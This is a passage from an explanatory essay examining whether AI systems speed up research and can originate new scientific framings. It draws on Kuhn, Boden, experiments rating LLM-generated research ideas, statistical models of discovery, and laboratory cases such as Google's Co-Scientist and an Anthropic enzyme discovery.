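The loop can also run into bottlenecks. Human labour is one if agents help with only some parts of research, perhaps because they lack "taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas deserve attention. Computing power for experiments is another. It is unclear whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, since the one estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive. They suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both. If doubling either alone did little but doubling both did a lot, the two would be complements. Research managers could answer the same questions about framing and execution.

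Even a real acceleration might be brief. If training a model involves two processes and AI improves only one, that process may eventually need almost no resources, and the total will then depend on the other. The analyst's project could never go more than five times as fast for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where verifying results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. AI could therefore get much better at improving its own code without improving as much in other fields, such as geology.

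A person in the loop does not necessarily slow it much. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model of the same process, in which improvements in AI take time to affect research and some of their benefit is lost along the way. In that model, people can keep a substantial part in the work without weakening the loop, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. The speed of human judgement therefore matters more than the number of steps people take part in.

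### Whether science gains speed or loses breadth

Outside software and AI research, there is little good evidence on how AI affects whole organisations. A much-cited 2024 paper on AI in a materials laboratory isn't reliable evidence, because MIT disowned it in 2025 over doubts about its data. Publication records cover all of science, but they measure papers and citations, and more papers don't necessarily mean faster progress.

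*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. It used a language model to classify papers as using AI or not, based on their titles and abstracts, and the classifications matched those of human experts well on a sample. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and came to lead research projects 1.37 years earlier.

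Scientists who take up AI may simply have been more productive already. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. Most of the study period predates language models, so "AI" here often means older statistical methods for finding patterns in data. The results for the years since 2023 are preliminary.

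In the same study, teams on AI papers had on average 31% fewer junior scientists, meaning people who had not yet led a project, but only 11% fewer established ones. Junior scientists mostly carry out experiments and analyse data, and do more of the conceiving as they gain experience. This is what we would expect if AI replaces people who carry out research more readily than people who frame it, although projects built on existing data might need fewer juniors anyway. Jeannot worries that if a machine does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions may train fewer students, and eventually too few people will be able to judge the machine's work. That shortage would make the human bottleneck worse.

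Individual scientists gained, but their combined work covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues measured this by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and comparing how widely batches of AI papers and batches of other papers spread. The AI papers spread 4.63% less widely, and the difference was in the same direction in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists are crowding around popular problems without building on each other's work.

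They write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that science studies, but they didn't measure that directly. They compared AI papers with other papers and didn't follow science as a whole as AI spread. Papers that share any single method, such as electron microscopy, probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't. AI papers were also only 0.75% of the total over the whole period, though a much larger share by the end, so they could hardly have narrowed all of science by much.

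AI papers may cluster on certain topics because of the available data more than because of AI itself. Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, influence and funding made almost no difference to how common AI was, but the amount of data appeared to matter a great deal. One explanation is that AI leads scientists to leave questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena originate, for questions with plenty. If so, AI is narrowing science. Another is that scientists already working on data-rich topics adopted AI because it suited their work, in which case AI papers would cluster even though nobody had changed subject. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing what scientists studied before and after adopting AI with what similar scientists who didn't adopt it studied over the same period.

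Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for narrowing in a different way, by following whole fields over time. Their paper, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they drew random pairs of papers from a field and measured how much the scientific terms in them differed, from 0 (identical use of terms) to 1 (no overlap). If language models were pushing scientists towards the same topics, the average difference should have fallen faster after 2022.

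The measure barely changed in mathematics and physics. It fell faster in the health and life sciences, but mostly because journals standardised their formats, so more papers contained the same phrases about licences, ethics approval and author contributions. Most of the decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases. The remaining data for the health sciences still favoured a faster decline by about seven to one, but that evidence vanished when they left out 2025. The results for the life sciences were inconclusive. With only three years of data after 2022, the study can limit how large an effect might be but can't rule one out.

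The measure is also blunt. Two random papers from the same field have so little in common that the average distance is close to 1 in any year. If the field gained or lost a framing that shaped the work of a few hundred people, the average would hardly change.

Computer science is the field that clearly narrowed. Its average distance fell by 0.016 over the decade, but the decline began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since. The yearly number of computer science papers from North America grew by about 3,500 a year after 2022, up from about 1,200, but the field did not narrow any faster, whether or not AI helped write the additional papers.

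Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to computer scientists converging on subjects such as deep learning and generative AI. The term "large language models" was not among the field's thousand most common terms in 2015 but ranked 21st by 2025. AI therefore probably narrowed computer science, but mainly because so many people chose to study it.

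## What counts as a new framing or a new paradigm

According to premise 2, current AI systems do not originate new frames. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as a new frame. People on both sides of the debate do not consistently distinguish between new ideas, new framings and new paradigms, so an example of one can be mistaken for evidence about another.

### From a new answer to a new paradigm

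The coffee-machine director asked why revenue had fallen by 1.2 million euros. An analyst or agent could bring him something new in any of four senses.

| | What changes | At the coffee-machine firm |
|---|---|---|
| New answer | The reply to the question, found by familiar methods | The drop was largest in the northern region |
| New idea within a framing | A hypothesis or method that nobody had considered, for the same question | Some customers rented instead of buying |
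| New framing | The question, its concepts or what would count as an answer | What is a customer worth over the life of a machine? |
| New paradigm | The examples and standards by which a whole field works | Analysts throughout the trade judge firms by customer value and teach newcomers to do the same |

The rentals themselves belong in the second row. They account for the whole drop, and the director could have accepted them as the answer to his original question. An agent that only listed rentals as one more cause of lost sales would have had a good idea without reframing anything. The framing changes only when somebody stops treating a rental as a lost sale. As a rough test, a result is a reframing if the person who asked the question can't accept it without giving up an assumption behind the question.

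### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration finds ideas that are already allowed by the rules of an accepted style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. Transformation changes one of those rules, so that people can think of things the old rules excluded. For example, the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms excluded rings. Friedrich von Kekulé changed that rule when he proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up a new area of chemistry.

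Transformation comes closest to a new framing, but combination can lead to one too. Darwin took the idea of competition for scarce resources from the economist Thomas Malthus and applied it to living things, as Djajadikerta recounts in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. So language models might be able to reframe questions even if they only recombine what they have read.

This weakens one piece of evidence for premise 2. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) place methods of getting research ideas from language models on Boden's scale and conclude that current methods mostly combine or explore. But they classified each method by how it works, without judging the ideas it produced. For instance, they counted supplying a model with relevant papers as combination.

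Boden concedes that no sharp line separates exploring a space from transforming it, because even a trivial change of rule permits something new. The line also depends on how broadly one describes the space. Kekulé's ring broke the rule that carbon atoms form strings, but it was only an unexplored possibility in the space of all the ways atoms can bond. A critic could likewise describe any AI achievement as the exploration of some larger space. Jimenez and colleagues' contrast between exploring the adjacent possible and creating new spaces can be misused in this way unless somebody defines the space beforehand and applies the same definition to human work.

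BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s, is a clearer case. They rediscovered Boyle's law and Ohm's law from the original experimenters' data. Boden classes this as exploration, because the programmers had told them to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first. Scientists such as Galileo had to ask whether nature followed mathematical patterns at all.

### Normal science, crisis and revolution

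According to Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), most scientists spend their careers on "normal science", in which they take a paradigm for granted and work out its details, for example by measuring its constants more precisely or applying it to new cases. One reader found that the book used "paradigm" in at least 22 ways. In a later postscript, Kuhn reduced these to two: all the beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares, and the particular solved problems that its members use as models.

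An anomaly is a result that violates what the paradigm led scientists to expect. If important anomalies persist, a crisis may follow, in which scientists loosen the rules, try rival versions of the theory and argue about fundamentals. Sometimes they resolve the anomalies within the old paradigm, and sometimes they leave the problem for a later generation. A revolution occurs when they replace all or part of the paradigm with an incompatible one.

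Oxygen is Kuhn's main example in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of the same book. In 1774 the chemist Joseph Priestley collected the gas that red oxide of mercury gives off when heated. He first took it for nitrous oxide, and a year later for air with less than its usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, and had begun to base a new theory of combustion on it. Priestley had produced the same gas, which was a new result, but the new framing was Lavoisier's.

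Whether a discovery counts as a new framing depends as much on where the researcher started as on the result. Kuhn notes that many physicists fiercely opposed Ohm's law because accepting it meant redefining both "current" and "resistance". A student who starts from the modern definitions only has to find the formula, which doesn't require a new framing.

Critics have long objected that Kuhn makes science irrational. If each side argues from its own paradigm and no neutral standard exists, a revolution looks like a mere change of opinion. Kuhn invited this objection by writing that scientists who adopt a new paradigm early must do so "on faith". In the postscript he replied that the judgement scientists acquire from shared examples is systematic, tested over time and open to correction, even though nobody can reduce it to rules.

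His own history suggests that the critics are right mainly about the early years of a dispute. French opposition to the wave theory of light collapsed once Augustin Fresnel demonstrated a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. Siméon Poisson, an opponent, had derived the spot from the theory to show that the theory was absurd. Until such evidence exists, somebody has to choose a framing and defend it without proof, and nobody can judge whether an AI's choice is right either.

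### Lorentz, Wegener and AlphaFold

By 1905 the physicists Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein had essentially the same equations relating the measurements of observers moving relative to one another. In both theories a rod moving at speed v is shorter by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light the factor is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so a one-metre rod measures 80 centimetres. Lorentz thought that the rod physically shrank as it moved through the ether, the invisible medium that supposedly carried light. Einstein derived the shortening without an ether, by assuming that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers in uniform motion.

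Djajadikerta points out that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories at first explained the known data about equally well. Lorentz was still trying to explain why experiments failed to detect the ether, while for Einstein there was nothing to detect. Einstein's framing also led further, to the equivalence of mass and energy. A test that scored only predictions of the known data would have rated the two theories about the same. To tell whether an AI had reframed a problem, an examiner would have to look at which assumptions it had dropped and which new questions that made possible.

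The meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because he couldn't explain what would move a continent. Geologists accepted a version of it only in the 1960s, after studies of the ocean floor produced evidence that new crust forms along underwater ridges.

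In 1912, Wegener treated the positions of the continents as something to explain instead of a fixed background. This was a new framing, and it became a paradigm half a century later. An AI's proposal could likewise be a new framing even if experts today reject it. But most proposals that experts reject are wrong, and Kuhn observes that people who desert a tradition early because a new theory appeals to them have often been misled.

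AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system trained on databases of known proteins, predicts a protein's folded structure from its amino acid sequence. Many biologists now consult a predicted structure before, or instead of, spending months determining one by experiment. The system came with no new theory of why proteins fold as they do. The problem of predicting structure from sequence was decades old, and so was the standard for a right answer, agreement with structures measured in the laboratory. AlphaFold therefore supplied an enormous number of new answers to an existing question, and the people who built it had new ideas about method.

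Kuhn thinks Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 changed the paradigm of the specialists concerned, even though it caused no obvious upheaval in theory for at least a decade. Physicists had probably been producing X-rays without knowing it, so they had to shield familiar equipment and redo earlier work. AlphaFold did not discredit earlier work in this way, but it may have changed what biologists accept as an answer, since a confident prediction can now replace a measured structure for some purposes. That would be a modest new framing, but the biologists made it when they decided how far to trust the predictions.

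### Evidence for each of the four acts

An AI could be good at one of the four acts of reframing and hopeless at another, so each needs its own evidence.

A failing framing is harder to notice than it seems in hindsight, because standard methods can hide the failure. To identify a gas, Priestley and Lavoisier mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measured what was left. Oxygen left about one volume, as ordinary air did, so both men took it for air. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide with oxygen, and almost no gas was left.

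Experimenters could test whether an AI notices when the usual framing fails by giving it real records without hinting that anything is wrong. They would also have to include records for which the usual framing works, because an AI that questioned every framing would catch all the failures but still be useless.

Sometimes the records leave out what matters. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr found that London's cholera deaths fell with height above the Thames, and he blamed bad air collecting in low places. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's figures could have predicted deaths well but would never have identified a waterborne microorganism as the cause, because nobody had recorded one. That is probably right about the microorganism, but John Snow traced cholera to water without identifying the microbe. In 1854 he combined deaths registered by Farr's office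 with information about which company supplied each house's water. An AI could show the same ability by asking for a measurement that its data lack.

To credit an AI with proposing a framing, judges need a full record of what people told it beforehand. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, as Shakespeare did. She deserves credit for imagination, though perhaps not if an adult had encouraged such comparisons and mentioned one of the key ideas. Similarly, a manager who asks an agent whether sales figures understate the value of customers has already done most of the reframing.

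Evidence of selecting takes longer to collect. The AI would have to choose among several framings before anyone knew which would succeed, and researchers would later compare its choices with people's choices and with random ones. The wait could be long. Copernicus's theory suggested that Venus has phases, but astronomers first saw them, by telescope, about sixty years after his death. A quicker method is to have reviewers rate the framings, as some research agents do by simulating peer review. But Djajadikerta expects a real reframing to score badly in simulated review, for the same reasons that human reviewers have resisted such work. A high rating from either kind of reviewer is therefore poor evidence that an AI selects well.

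A good defender of a framing answers objections, names evidence that would settle the matter, and gives up the framing if that evidence goes against it. Persistence alone doesn't show that an AI can defend a framing, since Priestley defended phlogiston to the end of his life. Experimenters would have to give the AI both good and empty objections and check that it yields only to the good ones.

A person and an AI can also split the four acts between them. A person might choose among framings that an AI proposed, or an AI might notice a failure and leave the rest to a person. "AI can't reframe" could therefore mean that AI fails at one act or at all four, and the difference greatly affects how many people a project needs.

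### New to the proposer and new to the world

Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is valuable and new to the person who has it, and also historically creative if nobody has had it before. The girl's comparison is only psychologically creative. The same is true of the coffee-machine analyst's new question if she thought of it herself, because marketing already has the concept of a customer's lifetime value, but the firm benefits as much as it would if nobody had thought of it before.

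Historical novelty is hard to prove, even for a person's idea, because a search can find an earlier source but can't show that none exists. In practice, people ask experts whether they have seen the idea before. If no expert recognises a scientist's idea, she probably didn't get it from an obscure thesis that all of them had missed. But a language model trained on trillions of words may well have processed that thesis, so the experts' failure to recognise an idea is weaker evidence of novelty when the idea comes from a model.

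Searching the training data would help, but developers seldom publish it, and a keyword search can miss the same idea in other words or another language. For the same reasons, it is also hard to tell whether an idea is new to the model. Researchers could address this by training a model only on text written before a chosen year, so that any later discovery would be new to it. If the model made such a discovery, it would show psychological creativity, meaning that it produced an idea new to itself, and this is what matters for judging its ability. A claim to scientific priority also requires historical novelty, meaning that no one has had the idea before.

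### Small revolutions and large ones

Revolutions are a poor standard for judging ordinary work. Boden notes that even Francis Crick and James Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA, spent most of their time exploring the possibilities opened up by their rare transformative ideas. Almost no working scientist produces anything like relativity, so an AI that never did would not be unusual. The computer scientist Seymour Papert called it the "superhuman human fallacy" to dismiss AI because it can't match the greatest human achievements. Skill at ordinary work also doesn't show that an AI could bring about a revolution, since an agent that reframed sales reports well might still be useless in a crisis in physics.

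Everyday research and analysis mostly need someone to see that an existing framing suits a case nobody has applied it to. Many small revolutions fall between this and the great ones. Kuhn stresses in his postscript that a revolution may affect a community of fewer than twenty-five people and look like ordinary progress to everyone else. These small communities may be the best place to look for evidence about AI, because a researcher could interview all the specialists in one and find out within a few years whether they had changed how they work.

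The name of a research category is not evidence that the systems in it have changed a paradigm. Liang and colleagues, for example, class systems under "paradigm-shift exploration" if they search for alternative concepts, connections between fields or new directions, all of which a system can do without changing anyone's paradigm.

A single author, human or AI, also probably cannot produce a paradigm alone. Kuhn writes that a new paradigm often emerges all at once in the mind of one person immersed in a crisis. But he also defines a paradigm as something a community shares, and recognises no higher standard for choosing one than that community's assent. These claims are consistent only if the individual produces what Kuhn elsewhere calls a candidate for paradigm. Wegener's theory of continental drift, for example, was a candidate that became a paradigm when geologists built their work on it.

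The complaint that no AI has produced a new paradigm therefore partly reflects how long adoption takes. A person who proposed a new framing in 2026 would also have to wait for others to adopt it. A fairer comparison would have judges assess new framings from people and AI systems without knowing which came from which.

If AI agents come to do much of a field's research, it will be less clear whose acceptance establishes a new paradigm. In Kuhn's account, scientists adopt a new paradigm a few at a time and for different reasons, and the early converts improve it until it can persuade others. A thousand agents running on the same model might adopt a framing within an hour, but their agreement would add little to one agent's opinion.

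## Whether language models produce new research ideas

Proposing is the easiest of the four acts of reframing to test. Experimenters can collect ideas from people and from a language model, then have experts rate them without knowing which came from the model. Almost all the experiments so far have tested new ideas for questions that people had already framed.

### Ratings before and after the work

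*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals written by people with proposals written by AI. The study recruited more than 100 researchers who study how computers process language. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, such as reducing factual errors in language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then put every proposal into the same style so that the writing wouldn't reveal the source, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10.

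The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for people's ideas. The AI's average rose to 5.81 when one of the experimenters picked its best ideas by hand. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot. The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

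In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the ratings predicted how well the ideas would do once carried out. They randomly assigned proposals from the first study to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a proposal and wrote a four-page paper on the result. Other researchers reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and people's ideas scored higher on many measures.

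With only 43 projects, that reversal is weak evidence that people had the better ideas. The larger fall in the AI's scores is stronger evidence, but it shows a failing in the reviewers as much as in the AI, because they had overrated its proposals on paper. A proposal can sound promising even if its method needs data that nobody has, or a simpler method works just as well. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since carrying out an idea doesn't change how new it is. Reviewers may have lowered every score for papers with weak results, or a full paper may have made it easier to see how close the idea was to earlier work.

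Gupta and Pruthi (2025) found evidence for the second explanation in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and asked them to look for matching earlier work. In 24% of the documents, the experts found a method that was paraphrased or heavily borrowed from an existing paper without credit. Automatic plagiarism checks were little help because the wording differed. A reviewer who doesn't know the earlier paper would score such a proposal as original, which could account for part of the AI's lead in 2024.

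These results come from tests of models that are now about two years old. Newer models may well propose better ideas, but they can probably also write more convincing proposals for bad ones.

### Three hundred ideas or fifty-six

A language model can repeat itself often, which readers can't tell from a single good idea. When Si, Yang and Hashimoto had their agent generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, only about 200 of them were distinct.

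Different models also repeat one another. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues compared models' answers to open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. A person who consults a second model may therefore get the same opinion again.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, found a similar lack of variety in research ideas. They extracted statements about methods from 16,068 papers on language models and grouped them into 273 recurring concepts. An "idea" in their experiment is a combination of three concepts, which a language model then writes up as a short proposal. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a new and feasible combination 300 times, in separate requests. Judged by how many concepts they shared, the 300 ideas had only as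 much variety as 56 completely different ones. The equivalent figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, was 97. Of all the pairs of concepts that appeared in either model's ideas, about 12% appeared in both, compared with about 1% expected for two random lists of the same length.

Much of this sameness came from how the ideas were requested. When Claude produced all 300 combinations in one request and could see its earlier choices, the figure rose from 56 to 198. Even then, 82% of the ideas shared at least two of their three concepts with another idea on the list. The coffee-machine analyst who wants to try many rough framings should therefore ask for them in one request.

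Artiles and colleagues went further and searched for ideas that researchers would be unlikely to reach by themselves. They trained one small model to estimate coherence, which is how plausibly three concepts could belong in one paper, from the combinations in existing papers. They trained another to estimate availability, which is how close a combination lies to the past work of any group among 39,791 authors. A program then ranked all 3.35 million possible combinations by

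score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

The program picks the combinations most like existing papers when β is 0, and those furthest from what anybody works on when β is 1. At β = 0.7, the top 300 combinations had as much variety as 225 completely different ideas.

The variety apparently did not lower the ideas' quality. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave these ideas and Claude's the same average, 4.03. But combinations drawn at random scored 3.75, ahead of Gemini's 3.68. Claude had written up every combination, including the random ones, so fluent writing may have made weak ideas look respectable. The study also used ten ideas from each method and one rating per idea, so it could detect only large differences.

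Artiles and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict research. They rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and compared its top 10,000 combinations, out of 1.14 million, with the 2,424 that appeared in 2025 papers. Ranking by coherence alone found 762 of them, against about 21 by chance. Only 29 of the 762 combined three concepts that had never appeared together in a paper before, against 12 by chance. Giving unavailability some weight, with β at 0.4, raised this number to 40, but at 0.6 it fell to 16, little better than chance. The ideas that people rated came from a setting of 0.7.

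That drop doesn't necessarily mean that the method fails, because an idea that researchers are unlikely to think of should be missing from the following year's papers. But bad ideas are missing from them too, so the test can't distinguish good ideas that people overlooked from ideas they were right to ignore. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that it would take years to find out. Two of them co-founded a company that develops commercial tools of this kind.

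The ranking method can't add a concept that the papers lack, so in Boden's terms it combines existing ideas. It does show that a model's preference for familiar ideas can change, but the preference can return as the ideas are developed. An automated pipeline turned ten ideas from Claude and ten from the ranking method into research reports. Two of Claude's ideas centred on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of the resulting reports did. None of the reports on the ranking method's ideas centred on it.

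### Why discoveries come with errors

One argument for premise 2 is that a language model can only give back what was in its training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise account of how the data limit discovery, starting from a statistical method for estimating how much remains unseen.

Suppose the coffee-machine firm has read 1,000 complaints, and 50 of them describe a fault that no other complaint mentions. The Good–Turing estimate is that 50 / 1,000 = 5% of future complaints will describe a fault the firm has never heard of. If nearly every fault had already come up many times, the firm could expect few new ones. Statisticians call the probability of unseen cases the missing mass.

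Kalai and Vempala used this estimate in 2024 to explain hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. A well-calibrated model gives statements probabilities that match how often they occur, so it has to leave some probability for statements it hasn't seen. If nearly all unseen statements are false, the share of its output that is false will be at least roughly the share of its training data made up of facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala also assumed that every unseen statement was equally likely to be true, which would make discovery practically impossible.

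Uzunoglu and colleagues replace that assumption. They suppose that the data make some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true, and they call this set the frontier. Let each statement in the frontier have a probability of being true between p and q. Let m be the share of training examples that are facts seen only once, and let r be the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, where almost everything is false. For a well-calibrated model with a large training set, the expected share of its output that consists of discoveries lies roughly between

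p × (1 − r) × m and q × m

With m at 20%, p at 10%, q at 30% and r at 50%, between 1% and 6% of the model's statements would be discoveries. If every frontier statement has a 10% chance of being true, the model also makes nine errors at the frontier for each discovery. Staying with safer statements improves that ratio but yields discoveries closer to what people already know.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the account in two fields, using small open models from OpenAI and Google. In materials science, the model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of the crystal structure, and had to give the exact formula. The training data came from a November 2024 snapshot of a public database, and the test materials were added to it later, by September 2025. In genomics, the model had to propose one change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA to give it a specified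 level of activity in three kinds of cell. The test examples were a random part of a dataset that neither model had seen.

They varied the share of unique training examples from 0% to 100%, keeping the number of examples the same. A materials example counted as unique if no other example used the same set of elements. In both fields, both models found more of the right answers as this share rose. In another test, on materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, wrong answers also became more common, as the account predicts.

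Variety in the training data could also have produced this result, so Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the materials experiment, keeping the number of different sets of elements constant. Discoveries still increased with the share of single examples. However, raising that share from 0% to 40% also meant that the remaining sets of elements appeared six times each instead of twice. Training on the same data three or five times removed the relationship, apparently because the models became less well calibrated. Models trained only on genomics gained no general ability to discover materials.

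The experiments count against the claim that a model can only repeat its data, but they don't show that a model can reframe a question, because the experimenters fixed the question and the form of the answer, and an answer succeeded only if it exactly matched a recorded one. The project fits the common view of collaboration, since the researchers report that the theoretical ideas and the experiments were their own and that AI models checked the proofs and wrote the code.

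### Finding one good idea in a thousand

If a model's discoveries come mixed with errors, their value depends on how well someone can tell the two apart. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a judge passes 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. Out of 100,000 ideas, the judge passes 90 of the 100 good ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 bad ones. Of the 5,085 ideas that pass, about 1.8% are good.

The judge in this made-up example is much better than the reviewers in the experiments, but over 98% of the ideas it passes are still bad. The table shows the effect of a single change.

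| Change | Share of passed ideas that are good |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.8% |
| The judge passes every good idea | 2.0% |
| The judge passes 1% of bad ideas instead of 5% | 8.3% |
| One idea in 100 is good instead of one in 1,000 | 15.4% |
| A second judge, equally good, makes independent mistakes | 24.5% |

Bad ideas are so numerous that recognising more of the good ones hardly helps, and rejecting bad ones more reliably helps much more. Adding a second judge helps most, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. Two copies of one model wouldn't meet that condition, nor would two researchers who learned the same assumptions from the same supervisor.

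Whether 1.8% is good enough depends on how much time and money each test takes. At that rate, a researcher would have to try about 56 ideas to find one good one. At 100 hours per idea, the minimum in the execution study, that would take one person nearly three years. A program that checks an idea in a second would need about a minute. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws the same contrast between fields. In mathematics and program search, where checking is quick and costs almost nothing, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results that had stood for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

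People's role as judges would be secure if they were clearly better at judging than AI, but there is little evidence that they are. Artiles and colleagues had experts choose the better of two automatically produced research reports, and any two experts agreed only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of ten pairs of reports. This makes it about as good as an expert at predicting what experts think. These results don't show whether it can predict which ideas will work, and the execution study suggests that experts aren't very good at that.

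### Hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist

Laboratory cases are less tidy than these experiments, but they show how people and AI divide the work on real research questions. Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, notes that researchers set its objectives and decide which proposals to test. In one trial, it suggested compounds against an aggressive blood cancer. One of them, KIRA6, was most active against one of the tested cell lines and less active against two others. This result justifies further work but is a long way from a treatment. According to Nature Asia, the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both stress that a scientist would always be involved.

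In July 2026 Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is out of control in most cancers and that researchers have tried for decades to block. Overnight, according to Infobae's account of a feature in *Nature*, the system went through more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one. The remaining strategy concerned clusters of proteins that switch on the MYC gene. A company co-founded by the head of Pertl's laboratory was trying to dissolve such clusters, but Co-Scientist proposed sticking them together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Pertl's colleague Kalon Overholt said that they had never thought of anything like it.

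Before any of this, Pertl and Overholt had spent nearly an hour correcting the system's version of the question. In that version, the clusters were the drug instead of the target and always switched genes on, though some switch them off. Without the corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem.

The people therefore supplied and repaired the framing, and Co-Scientist supplied a new idea within it. This is a good example of a model producing a new idea, because the idea reversed the approach that experts close to the laboratory were pursuing. But nobody has reported that it works, and the original selection didn't account for the time and money needed to test it. When Pertl ran the request again weeks later, with the time and money of a doctoral project as limits, the system returned no viable hypothesis.

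The hour of correction only partly supports the common view. Somebody had to know the subject well enough to see that the question had gone wrong, but this doesn't show that a model couldn't have done so. Misreading a brief is different from being unable to frame a question, and a new colleague might have made the same mistake. The correction was also a small part of the work, even if everything else depended on it.

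In an earlier case that looked more impressive, Google announced in early 2025 that Co-Scientist had produced in two days, and ranked first, a hypothesis that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached but not yet published. The group had spent about ten years studying pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can spread genes for antibiotic resistance, and wanted to know why one family of these pieces turns up in so many species. They had concluded that the pieces take tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, and that the tail determines which species a piece can enter.

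Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the laboratory's ten years is misleading, because the laboratory had spent much of that time on experiments, while Co-Scientist did none. *New Scientist* reported that the system had also received a 2023 paper by the same team, which described how this family of DNA takes virus tails. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces. Combining them was still useful, and his own team had not found it easy.

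Penadés also asked the question after he knew that it had an answer. A researcher starting such a project can't know whether the puzzle is worth ten years or whether it is the right one. The test removed that uncertainty, so it measured the ability to propose an answer under unusually good conditions and provided almost no evidence about the ability to choose a question.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

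People gave less direction in a case that Anthropic announced in September 2026. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Anthropic's agents made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use some reverse transcriptases as laboratory tools. The new ones sit beside repeated stretches of DNA that resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing method.

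According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the scientists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. A search by 950 AI agents took 21 hours and found 3,500 candidates, later narrowed to 20. One agent noticed repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. This might matter because, according to the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss other oddities until an expert looks through the results. The agent found the repeats by looking at the DNA directly.

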